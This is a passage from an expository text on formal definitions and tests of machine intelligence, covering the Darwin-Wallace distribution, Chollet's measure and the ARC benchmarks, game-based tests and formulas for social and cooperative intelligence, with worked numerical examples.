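In nature, the size of a species' population is a poor guide to the intelligence of its members, because many species whose members adapt poorly outnumber humans by several orders of magnitude. A simulation can avoid this problem by giving every agent the same body, so that only behaviour affects which agents survive. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that selection among such agents will favour "mind-reading" and "manipulation", terms they take from the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues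 apply these terms only when an individual forms a mental representation of another and uses it to compete or cooperate, which excludes an anteater's inborn way of dealing with ants.

### Building the Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues name their distribution after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both proposed the theory of natural selection. The construction begins with a base environment, which is a set of rules with places for m agents. In each step it receives an action from every agent and returns an observation and a reward to each. Rewards here run from −1 to 1. The rules must treat all agents alike, so swapping two agents' places makes no difference to how they fare. The base environments get the familiar weighting by program length:

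p_E(μ) = 2^(−K(μ))

Agents are programs too, so they can have a prior of the same form:

p_A(π) = 2^(−K(π))

A populated environment σ consists of a base environment and m agents. Its starting probability is the product of the separate probabilities:

p_S(σ) = p_E(μ) × p_A(π₁) × p_A(π₂) × … × p_A(πₘ)

For example, a 6-bit base environment with two agents of 3 and 5 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384. Replacing the 5-bit agent with a 25-bit one lowers the weight by a factor of about a million. Fixing m ensures that every environment contains agents, but at this stage nearly all of these agents are very simple.

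Multiplying the probabilities treats the agents as independent of each other and of the base environment. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that this is false of the real world and of evolution, but defend the assumption because it lets them study the parts separately. It also makes a population of one kind of agent even less likely than program length alone would. Three copies of a 20-bit agent count as 60 bits under this rule, although a single program could describe the agent once and repeat it three times in little more than 20 bits.

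Selection then changes the population. After each step, an agent dies with a probability that depends on R, the mean of the rewards it has received so far:

d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

The number δ (delta) controls how much rewards affect survival, and ε (epsilon) is a background risk that even a perfect agent runs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want both to be small, but larger values make the effect easier to see. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, agents with steady mean rewards fare like this:

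| Mean reward R | Chance of dying at each step | Average lifetime | Chance of surviving ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 steps | 34.9% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 2.9 steps | 1.3% |
| −1 | 0.60 | 1.7 steps | 0.01% |

After ten steps, an agent with the maximum reward is about 26 times as likely to be alive as one with a mean reward of 0. New agents replace those that die. Because R is the agent's own reward, this rule selects for agents that earn high rewards, whether by cooperating or by exploiting others. A rule that selects for cooperation would need a different score.

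At each step there is also a probability c that a new base environment, drawn from p_E, replaces the current one while the agents stay. If c is 0, the agents keep the same environment forever and can specialise in it. Frequent changes favour agents that can adapt to new rules and deal with the other agents, who are still there when the rules change.

After i steps, this process gives each agent π a probability q_i(π) of occupying a place. The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i uses these probabilities instead of the agents' original prior:

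p_i(σ) = p_E(μ) × q_i(π₁) × q_i(π₂) × … × q_i(πₘ)

At degree 0 this is the starting distribution. At higher degrees, sophisticated agents should become more likely, as mammals are more likely on Earth today than in the Precambrian. The measure of an agent's intelligence would be its expected reward in environments drawn from p_i. Only the weights differ from Legg and Hutter's approach. Larger values of i and m give a more social measure.

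The process is much simpler than biological evolution, with no genes, reproduction, inheritance or mutation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues left out everything not strictly necessary because they wanted to isolate an agent's ability to adapt to others.

### Where the replacements come from

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues let the new agents come from either the original prior p_A or the evolving distribution q. The whole proposal depends on which distribution is used, but they don't discuss the difference.

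If replacements always come from p_A, then in the long run an agent's share of the places is proportional to its prior probability times its average lifetime. In the table, lifetimes range from 1.7 to 10 steps, so selection can increase the best agent's share relative to the worst agent's by a factor of 6 at most. An agent whose program is three bits longer than its rival's starts out 8 times as rare, so it would remain rarer even if it always got the maximum reward and its rival always got the minimum. The limit is (δ + ε)/ε, so a smaller ε raises it, but good agents with long programs would still be very rare at any degree unless their records were almost perfect.

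If replacements come from q, success compounds, so a better agent's disadvantage in program length is no longer permanent. Suppose nearly all the places hold agents with a mean reward of 0, and an agent with a mean reward of 1 is 1,024 times as rare because its program is ten bits longer. In each step, the better agent keeps 90% of its places and gets its share of the 35% that fall vacant, so its numbers grow by a quarter. The ordinary agents lose 35% of their places and regain nearly all of them. The better agent catches up in about 30 steps, although in practice its reward would probably change as it met more copies of itself.

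Insa-Cabrera and colleagues settle the matter in their restatement by drawing replacements from the previous generation's distribution. The Darwin-Wallace distribution can serve its intended purpose only in a version like this one.

### Certified agents in place of evolution

Nobody could run this process as defined, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose artificial selection as a practical substitute. Testers put a first generation of agents, whose intelligence is still unknown, into a multi-agent environment. After enough steps, each agent has an average reward. The testers keep agents with good results (with some element of chance), remove those with bad results and add new ones. They repeat this over a variety of environments, then use agents certified at one level to populate the test for the next.

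The procedure is meant to avoid a circularity that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe. A game's difficulty depends on the opponents' intelligence as well as the rules, so a tester who wants to measure intelligence with games must already know how intelligent the opponents are. Building the test in levels solves this problem because each level relies only on measurements from the level below. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues observe in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that sport is similar, since assessing a player requires suitable team-mates and opponents as well as competent judges.

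Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare their certified-agent test with the Turing test, which also places a machine among other intelligent agents. Unlike the Turing test, theirs doesn't require human agents or human language. Designers can vary how much cooperation it calls for by having agents compete for limited rewards in some environments and share rewards in others. The test could in principle continue past human intelligence, because the best agents so far always become the next set of co-players.

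Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that a highly intelligent agent might score worse at a low level of the ladder than a less intelligent one, perhaps because it expects more subtlety from its co-players than they have. They propose letting such an agent enter again at a higher level, where it could find its right place. This works only if the testers keep readmitting agents that failed, so a certificate is good evidence of ability, but a failure is only weak evidence that an agent lacks it.

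A harder problem is that agents may not fit a single ranking. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, point to football leagues, where two teams may draw repeatedly while a third regularly beats one of them and loses to the other. If the same is true of agents, the level at which an agent earns its certificate depends partly on which other agents were present. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also report that evolution in artificial-life simulations eventually stops making progress, and their procedure does not guarantee that newcomers will keep getting better.

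By 2014, two of the original authors, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, had become more cautious. They write that it isn't easy to derive either a definition of social intelligence or a procedure for building tests from the recursive distribution. They still suggest a more modest use of the idea, in which a test could begin with co-players who are not too clever and then move towards the level of the agent under test as its results come in. In 2012, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had already concluded from experiments that even one generation of simple co-players can make a test much harder.

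### How much the new distribution leaves open

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the Darwin-Wallace distribution relies on K, which no algorithm can compute. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest substitutes such as Levin's Kt, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, give its definition:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log(running time of p) : U(p) = x }

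With logarithms to base 2, doubling a program's running time adds as much to Kt as one extra bit of length. A 20-bit program that runs for about a million steps therefore has a Kt of at most 40. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that their distribution would still be intractable even with these computable weights.

Other agents add another difficulty. A predator may try to predict where its prey will go while the prey tries to predict the predator. If one is better at inference, it has the advantage. But if both can learn any computable pattern, each is trying to predict a program that is trying to predict it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the elusive-model paradox. They say that the pair will then run into the halting problem, the fact that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever finish, and that some of their decisions would therefore take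 forever.

These objections are not decisive against the proposal as a definition, because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues can give the same reply as Legg and Hutter, that a definition need not be a usable test. The number of free choices is a more serious weakness. Legg and Hutter's formula leaves the reference machine open, while the Darwin-Wallace distribution needs one reference machine for environments, another for agents, values for m, i, δ, ε and c, and a replacement rule. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that this yields infinitely many definitions, and they offer no way to choose among them.

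These choices affect which kinds of agent count as intelligent. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, an agent that earns nothing during its first ten steps while it learns has only a 1.3% chance of surviving to use what it has learned. Selection would then favour agents with good habits built in, which is roughly how the anteater succeeds. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0002, about half of such learning agents would survive a thousand steps without earning anything. The value of c also matters. If c is 0.01 and even the best agents die at a rate of 0.1 per step, each has less than one chance in ten of reaching a second environment, so the test barely measures their ability to adapt to one.

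Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also concede, in a footnote, that they may not need a new distribution. Some reference machine could make the universal prior match theirs, at least approximately, if one ignores running time and leaves out some environments without agents. Such a machine would be a programming language in which environments containing other agents have short descriptions. They reply that finding this machine would be much the same task as defining the Darwin-Wallace distribution. This is fair, but their objection then applies to the universal prior on ordinary reference machines, so someone who likes Legg and Hutter's formula could accept the objection and keep the formula by changing the machine.

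Legg and Hutter's suggestion to measure complexity relative to background knowledge, such as Wikipedia, works similarly. It replaces K(μ) with K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program that specifies μ when given the background knowledge D as input. If an environment takes 1,000 bits to specify without D but 60 with it, its weight rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁶⁰. This is like using a reference machine with D built in. The change can reduce an environment's weight by at most a fixed factor, since a program can ignore D.

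Wikipedia might not help much in specifying co-players. It describes chess, the prisoner's dilemma and a good deal of human behaviour, but a description of a chess player would still have to be turned into a program that plays chess. A library of working agents would be more useful. If D held about a million of them, a 20-bit index would identify any one, however long its program was. D could be the collection of agents that the certification procedure had produced so far, and then the two proposals would largely merge.

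One difference would remain, because conditioning on D raises the weight of populated environments but lowers the weight of empty ones by at most a fixed factor. An empty environment of 3 bits would still weigh about 130,000 times as much as one that needed 20 bits for a single co-player, even before counting the rules of the game. The Darwin-Wallace distribution avoids this by requiring m agents in every environment. Legg and Hutter could add the same requirement, but they would then be deciding in advance to exclude every environment without other agents, including solitary mazes, puzzles and number sequences.

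## The case for environments that people can learn to handle

Legg and Hutter's measure and the Darwin-Wallace distribution both weight environments by a formal rule that doesn't refer to people. Other researchers think a measure is useful only if someone first decides which tasks matter, and most of them choose the tasks that people can learn.

### Weights chosen for relevance

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, took Legg and Hutter's formula as his starting point but wanted it to fit people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised. His measure, pragmatic general intelligence, scores an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to one weighting over environments and another over goals. In simplified form it is

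Σ w(μ) · w(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g), summed over environments μ and goals g

Here w(μ) is the weight of the environment, w(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment, and V is how well agent π achieves the goal. Legg and Hutter have no separate weight for goals, because their environments issue the rewards. They treat making dinner in a kitchen and counting the kitchen's tiles as two environments, which get equal weight if the programs describing them are equally long.

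Suppose the kitchen has a weight of 0.1, and one agent scores 0.8 at cooking dinner and 0.2 at counting tiles, while a second agent does the reverse. If the two goals have equal weights, both agents get 0.05. If dinner has 90% of the weight, the first agent gets 0.074 and the second gets 0.026.

Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any real intelligence with limited resources will reflect the tasks and environments for which it developed. If so, averaging agents' performance over all computable environments tests them mostly on things they had no reason to be good at.

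A tester who is free to choose the weights could choose them so that a particular agent wins. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, had suggested a less arbitrary choice, which weights goals and environments by how easily agents with bodies could communicate them to one another. He hoped to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality, and excessive anthropomorphism". His weights would reflect social life even for solitary tasks, which would count for more if one agent could easily explain them to another.

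Goertzel's second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, adjusts the score for the computing resources the agent uses. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) calls this kind of adjustment seriously flawed because "hyperactive" agents can exploit it. For example, an agent that scores 0.8 with 100 units of computing gets 0.008 per unit, while one that acts at random and scores 0.05 with a single unit gets 0.05 per unit, about six times as much. The paper instead favours giving every agent the same time limit and counting what it achieves within that limit.

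Goertzel later became more doubtful about single scores. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes intelligence as open-ended, with skill at achieving goals as only one of several measurable aspects.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticises existing tests for a different reason. They measure skill, which a developer can produce at almost any known task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Chollet's example is a table that stores past situations and copies the response from the most similar one. With enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game, though it hardly generalises.

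He saw the same problem in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a stated scope of tasks, given the system's prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Each task in the scope contributes roughly

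value × skill × GD / (P + E)

The value is how much the tester cares about the task. The other quantities use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and let K(S|A) be the number of bits needed to specify S given the initial system A.

- P, prior knowledge, is the fraction of S that the initial system already supplies: (K(S) − K(S|A)) / K(S).
- E, experience, adds up the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of training, again as a fraction of K(S).
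- GD, generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of S still missing when someone has both the initial system and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

The full formula takes an expected value over the courses of training that lead to the required skill, then averages over the tasks. Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. The first two each start with 20 bits of the solution, and for both, the simplest training solution and the initial system together leave 40 bits missing. The third has the whole solution built in.

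| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Built-in solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because the formula counts information again if the learner failed to absorb it the first time. The third system gets no credit, although it would get full credit under Υ for succeeding in that environment.

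Chollet accepts much of Legg and Hutter's work. He quotes their one-sentence summary with approval, and adds that an agent can be general only if it can learn tasks that nobody told it about in advance. He also uses the same mathematical tools, but he treats Occam's razor in almost the opposite way. If the simplest program that fits the training data also works after training, the task's generalization difficulty (GD) is zero and the task adds nothing to the agent's score.

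Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. The point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra information, which the simplest summary of the past leaves out. Like the game with the $10 notes, though, this is only one case in which the razor fails.

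The formula has the same practical problem as theirs, because nobody can compute K. Chollet admits that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that have similar prior knowledge and can learn the same tasks to the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach that level. He offers this definition as a useful goal for researchers and doesn't claim that it is the only true one.

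### From ARC to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with the definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average) in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to construct the second one exactly. The original ARC had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks. 200 of the evaluation tasks were private, so that developers couldn't solve them in advance and build the answers into their systems.

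To keep the comparison with people fair, the tasks avoid language and school knowledge. They require only what some developmental psychologists think humans are born with, including basic geometry and the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things act towards goals, and that small quantities can be counted and compared.

The evidence that people could solve ARC's tasks was thin at first, with three people with high IQs having solved all of them between them. Chollet wrote that existing machine learning could not meaningfully approach the test, and suggested that a machine at human level on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it with earlier hopes about chess.

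Machines have since reached very high scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. These results do not settle whether Chollet's suggestion was right, because he also said that nobody had established how well ARC scores predict success at anything else.

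He had also listed the format as a weakness. People usually solve problems by trying something and seeing what happens, while an ARC task fixes all its examples in advance. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, instead uses small games whose rules players must discover by acting. Every AI run leaves a record of moves and reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning to find where the models went wrong. A person then checked the findings.

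People can solve all of the environments. The April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the test, reports a score of 0.50% for the best AI model at the time of release. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores differ by 37 points, which is more than Claude Opus 5's entire score. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and sends back its actions. The foundation's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the foundation treats the 62.7% score from this harness as the one to compare with other systems. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the material available to the model when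 it chooses an action.

A model that sees only part of the history needs other software to decide which part, so in the formal framework the agent is the model together with its harness. GPT-6 Astra in two different harnesses is therefore two agents, and both scores can be correct even if they differ. A comparison of models should hold the harness fixed, but a test of what a complete system can do should let the system's makers choose it. Under Chollet's definition, any knowledge of the task that the makers put into a harness would count as prior knowledge. General tools for managing context would count for little, because P, the measure of prior knowledge, includes only information relevant to the task.

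### Sampling the games that people play

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 chose one set of games. Schaul and his co-authors had proposed drawing games from a much larger space. They wanted to keep Legg and Hutter's weighted average but limit the environments to games, which run quickly and already interest many people. Their tester would write games in a special description language and draw simpler ones more often, measuring simplicity by both the length of a game's description and its running time. An agent's score would be its average over the games drawn so far, so the tester could stop at any point, though drawing more games would make the score more accurate.

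They also had to decide how to credit learning. Scoring improvement would reward an agent for hiding its skill in the early rounds, and scoring every round would penalise exploration. They chose to let the agent practise unscored until it announces that it is ready. The game then restarts, and only the results after the restart count. An agent that never announces gets zero. This removes the reason to play badly on purpose, but an agent that already knew the game would still do well, a problem Chollet later raised.

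Under the simplicity weighting, most of the games drawn would also be ones that nobody would choose to play. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, make this objection to universal distributions in general. They propose weighting games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on, and call the resulting distribution the "Multiverse of Human Games". It includes games that nobody has invented yet. They argue that people design games as practice for life, so the whole range of games should call on most of the abilities that life requires. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the co-authors, had objected in 2011 to taking people as the standard for intelligence, but the two positions are compatible because *AI GameStore* sets out to measure only human-like general intelligence.

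To approximate this distribution, Ying and colleagues began with 7,500 entries from Apple's charts in 15 countries and added 500 from the games shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and high ratings, then used a language model to pick those that would work as short browser games with a score. Another language model wrote simplified versions, which the researchers played and corrected. Each game took about half an hour to make, and the first set contains 100 games.

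Each of the 106 human participants played ten games, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played the same games, with the game pausing every second so that the model could choose its next moves. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. The models did worst at games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores, because the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games.

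The 8.5% figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root. Any score below 1% of the human median counts as 1%. A model that equalled the median person in 65 games and made no progress in the other 35 would score about 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give it about 65%. The tested models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and usually reached 10–30% of the human level in the rest. They date from 2025, when models did very poorly on this kind of task, so the result is probably a bad guide to what newer ones can do.

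The sample is much narrower than the distribution it is meant to represent. The selection favours casual games that take a few minutes and excludes games such as poker that require a lot of specific knowledge. Chart positions also reflect what people enjoy on their phones, which may have little to do with preparing for life. The paper's evidence for a link is mostly that play is common among animals and that some games are associated with better attention or spatial skills. Still, new games keep appearing and 90% of the test set is private, so developers would find it hard to prepare their systems for particular games.

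These scores, like most others, don't separate what a model learned from what it knew at the start. The research organisation Epoch AI tried to separate the two using Earthborne Rangers, a card game with unusual rules. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 because they started at a higher level. Epoch found no evidence that the ability to learn during play had improved. By Chollet's definition, the newer models showed more skill at this game but not more intelligence. The finding may not hold more widely, since it comes from one game and neither newer model is its maker's latest.

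### Equal weights on human abilities

Another way to use people as the standard is to list their mental abilities and test each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological account of how human abilities are related, and gives each a weight of 10%. The domains include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

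The domains are weighted equally so that the score reflects breadth. A finite list of domains makes equal weighting possible, but it is still a choice. If psychologists split one domain into two, that part of the mind would count double. A system that could never form a lasting memory could also score 90%, though most employers would find it hard to work with. Some researchers would rather publish the whole profile of abilities than combine it into one score.

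### Agents unlike people

Human-centred tests are poorly suited to agents that are not much like humans. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit such agents too, and *Universal Intelligence* adds that it should rest on principles unlikely to change over time. A collection of popular video games meets neither requirement. A robot that perceived the world by sonar might be very intelligent and still fail every game. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also complained that a test built around human surroundings may not help measure something far beyond the human level.

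Chollet replies that human intelligence is not universal either. He compares it with physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and throwing would probably be correlated, so one could speak of general fitness, but the fittest person alive could not survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the trivial method of always going to the farthest point. He concludes that all intelligence is relative to some scope of tasks, and that the human scope is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He accepts that very different intelligences could exist and have value.

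Chollet sees no reason why human efficiency should be an upper limit for machines. A machine could learn human tasks from less experience than people need, or it could also learn tasks beyond the human range. His formula would measure the first advantage, but a test that only counts correct answers would not. ARC-AGI-1, for example, can hardly distinguish between two systems that both score 98%, even if one needed a thousand times as much training. To measure the second advantage, someone would have to choose a wider scope of tasks.

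The reply is less convincing for non-human agents. Chollet says that people have a poor record of recognising intelligence unlike their own, and gives the camouflage of octopuses as an example. That seems as much a reason to distrust a human scope as to adopt one. His argument shows that a measure needs a scope, but his formula doesn't require it to be human, so a biologist could use tasks that matter to octopuses. Legg and Hutter's measure also has a scope, in effect, since half or more of its total weight may fall on a handful of very simple environments. The advantages of a human scope are mainly practical, because people can check whether a human task is sensible and can take the test themselves.

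A human scope should contain a lot of cooperation, but the tests built so far contain little. An ARC grid has no co-players. Ying and colleagues rate their games by how much social reasoning they require, and the models did worse on games that required more, but games that require sophisticated reasoning about several other agents are left for future work. Their scores also measure only the tested player's performance, so a player who won by ruining a partner's game would lose no points.

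## Extending the measures from individual to cooperative ability

An agent that cooperates well with one partner may only have learned that partner's habits, so a measure of cooperative ability has to vary the co-players as well as the task. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025), which reports on a contest for AI agents, starts from Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition of intelligence and separates an environment's rules from the other agents in it. It defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve goals that represent mutual gains, across a wide range of rules and co-players.

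### Separate weights for rules and co-players

Smith and colleagues don't rewrite Legg and Hutter's formula, but with their split it would look like this:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · Σ w(l) · V(π, μ, l)

The outer sum runs over sets of rules μ and the inner sum over groups of co-players l. V is agent π's expected reward under those rules with those co-players.

Weighting games and co-players separately makes little difference if both weights come from the universal prior, since capable opponents with long programs still get almost no weight. It matters when a tester chooses the co-players and makes their weights add up to 1 in every game, although the measure then depends on the tester's choice. With ten capable opponents weighted 1/10 each, a game whose rules take 20 bits keeps its weight of 2⁻²⁰, however long the opponents' programs are.

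Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo had published a formula with this structure in 2014. They define an environment without any agents in it. The environment has a number of slots that agents can fill, each with its own possible actions, observations and rewards. Noughts and crosses, for example, has two slots. An agent's reward may depend on everything all the agents have done so far.

An environment also divides its slots into teams. Two slots are in the same team if and only if they receive the same reward at every step. In RoboCup, a football competition for robots, slots 1 to 5 form one team and slots 6 to 10 the other. Agents cannot change teams, though they may form alliances with agents in other teams.

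A line-up assigns an agent to every slot, and the same agent may fill several. To test an agent, the tester leaves one slot of the line-up open and puts the agent there. An agent's social intelligence is its average result over environments, slots and line-ups:

Υ(π) = Σ w_M(μ) · Σ w_S(i, μ) · Σ w_L(l) · R_i(μ, l, π)

- M is the set of environments, and w_M(μ) is the weight of environment μ.
- w_S(i, μ) is the weight of slot i in that environment.
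- l is a line-up with slot i left open, and w_L(l) is its weight.
- R_i is the average reward per step that π can expect in slot i with the line-up l around it.

Rewards range from −1 to 1, so Υ does too if each set of weights adds up to 1. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also assume that a line-up's weight is the product of its members' weights, and that these weights are the same in every game. Two co-players with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 form a line-up with a weight of 0.1, whether the game is chess or football. The second assumption keeps the agents separate from the environments, and it is better suited to co-players that can function in many games than to specialists in one.

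To see the effect of the weights, suppose a test consists of two equally weighted games, each repeated for many rounds. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, slot 1 gets 1 and slot 2 gets −1, and if they differ, the scores are reversed. In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs rescaled to run from −1 to 1, both players get 1/3 if both cooperate and −1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets −1.

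One possible set of co-players is stubborn: 75% of its weight is on an agent that always shows heads and cooperates, and 25% on an agent that always shows tails and defects. Another set contains only a copier, which repeats whatever the tested agent did in the previous round. In the long run, three agents would score as follows:

| Tested agent | Score among stubborn co-players | Score with the copier |
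|---|---|---|
| Always shows heads and cooperates | 0 | 0.17 |
| Always shows tails and defects | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Learns the best reply to each co-player | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In matching pennies, the two inflexible agents lose in one slot what they win in the other, so only the prisoner's dilemma gives them different scores. Defecting scores higher against co-players that never react to it, but the copier answers each defection with another, which reverses the two agents' ranking. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo likewise emphasise that social intelligence, as they define it, depends mostly on the abilities of the other agents. They call their equations a skeleton because the formula doesn't define a specific measure until someone chooses the environments, the co-players and the weights.

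### Competition, cooperation and teams

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo distinguish two kinds of social intelligence. Competitive intelligence is the ability to perform as well as possible where other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative intelligence is that ability where other agents share the same rewards. The general formula averages over both cases, even though capable co-players make a game easier when they are team-mates and harder when they are opponents.

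A tester can separate competitive ability from cooperative ability by choosing the environments. A zero-sum game between teams of one is purely competitive. For pure cooperation, all the agents can form a single team, but the game must not be zero-sum, because teammates receive equal rewards, and equal rewards that add up to zero must all be zero. Football tests both abilities at once, because players cooperate with their teammates and compete against the other team.

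Only performance counts under these definitions. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo say that a generous, open or extroverted agent that earns very little reward is sociable but not socially intelligent.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's account of cooperation also leaves out the prisoner's dilemma, because its two players can receive different rewards and so are in different teams. They suggest that a tester could put the players in one team and give each the mean of their rewards. Each would then get 1/3 if both cooperate, 0 if one does and −1/3 if neither does. Each player would gain 1/3 by cooperating, whatever the other did, so the dilemma would disappear. A tester can use team rewards to measure whether agents coordinate well, but not whether they reach a mutual gain when their interests partly conflict, which is what Smith and colleagues set out to measure. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo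 leave spontaneous cooperation between agents in different teams for future work.

Another difficulty with team rewards is that a weak footballer in a strong team will win most matches. The formula partly addresses this by putting every tested agent into the same line-ups, so two agents' scores can differ only because of what each does and how the others respond. It does not separately measure how much an agent contributed to its team.

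### When an environment is social

A game with several players isn't necessarily social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate but identical mazes, unaware of each other. The tester could reward each agent for its own performance, adjust the two rewards so that they add up to zero, or give both agents the average. The last two schemes link the agents' rewards, but the agents still don't interact. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore propose a list of properties for checking whether a test is social and whether it works as a test. Most of these properties are numbers that depend on the tested agents and the co-players as well as on the game.

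Action dependency measures how much an agent's behaviour changes with its company. The tester places the agent in every pair of different line-ups, u and v, and compares what it does:

AD = weighted average of Δ(actions among u, actions among v)

In the simplest version, Δ is 0 if the two sequences of actions are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose an agent plays matching pennies once against an opponent that always shows heads and once against one that always shows tails. If the agent always shows heads, its action dependency is 0, but if it copies its opponent's last move, it is 1. This version of Δ is crude because a brief encounter at the start can alter everything an agent does afterwards, even if it never meets the others again.

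Reward dependency compares the agent's average rewards in the same way. A test needs both properties, since either can occur without the other. Two agents that follow fixed routes through separate mazes and each receive the average of their rewards have reward dependency without action dependency. If two agents greet each other but each earns a fixed wage, they have only action dependency.

To find out whether a game is cooperative or competitive, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo correlate the rewards in each pair of slots and average the results. Team-mates have a correlation of 1, and opponents in a zero-sum game between two teams have a correlation of −1. In their version of predator-prey, three predators chase one prey, so the correlations for the three pairs of team-mates and three pairs of opponents average 0. They also give a value of 0 for RoboCup, but under their definition the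 correlations for its 20 pairs of team-mates and 25 pairs of opponents average −1/9.

Averaging over pairs can make a game with unequal teams count as cooperative even when the teams are direct opponents. The video game Pac-Man pits one player against four ghosts, which makes six pairs of team-mates and four of opponents. If the two sides' rewards were exact opposites, the average would be 0.2, which is slightly cooperative. Adding more ghosts would raise the value further, even though each one would be another opponent for Pac-Man.

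### Cooperative anticipation

Agents with a common goal often need to anticipate what their partners will do. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo admit that this is hard to formalise in general, and they offer an approximation. In their Definition 34, two agents in the same team coordinate if they earn more together than each earns with a partner that acts at random. For a team of two, the benefit is

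ACoop = ¼ · ( R₁(π₁, π₂) + R₂(π₁, π₂) − R₁(π₁, random) − R₂(random, π₂) )

Here R₁ and R₂ are the average rewards in the two slots, and the brackets show which agents fill them. The factor of ¼ keeps the result between −1 and 1. In games with more than two slots, the definition averages over the possible line-ups in the remaining slots.

Suppose two agents repeatedly meet in a corridor. If both keep to their left or both keep right, they pass and each gets 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets −1. Two agents that always keep left earn 1 each, and either would average 0 with a random partner, so the benefit is ¼ × (1 + 1 − 0 − 0) = 0.5. If one always keeps left and the other always keeps right, the benefit is −0.5. The benefit can be close to 1 only in a task where a random partner nearly always fails, such as opening a lock that needs the same ten-digit code from both agents.

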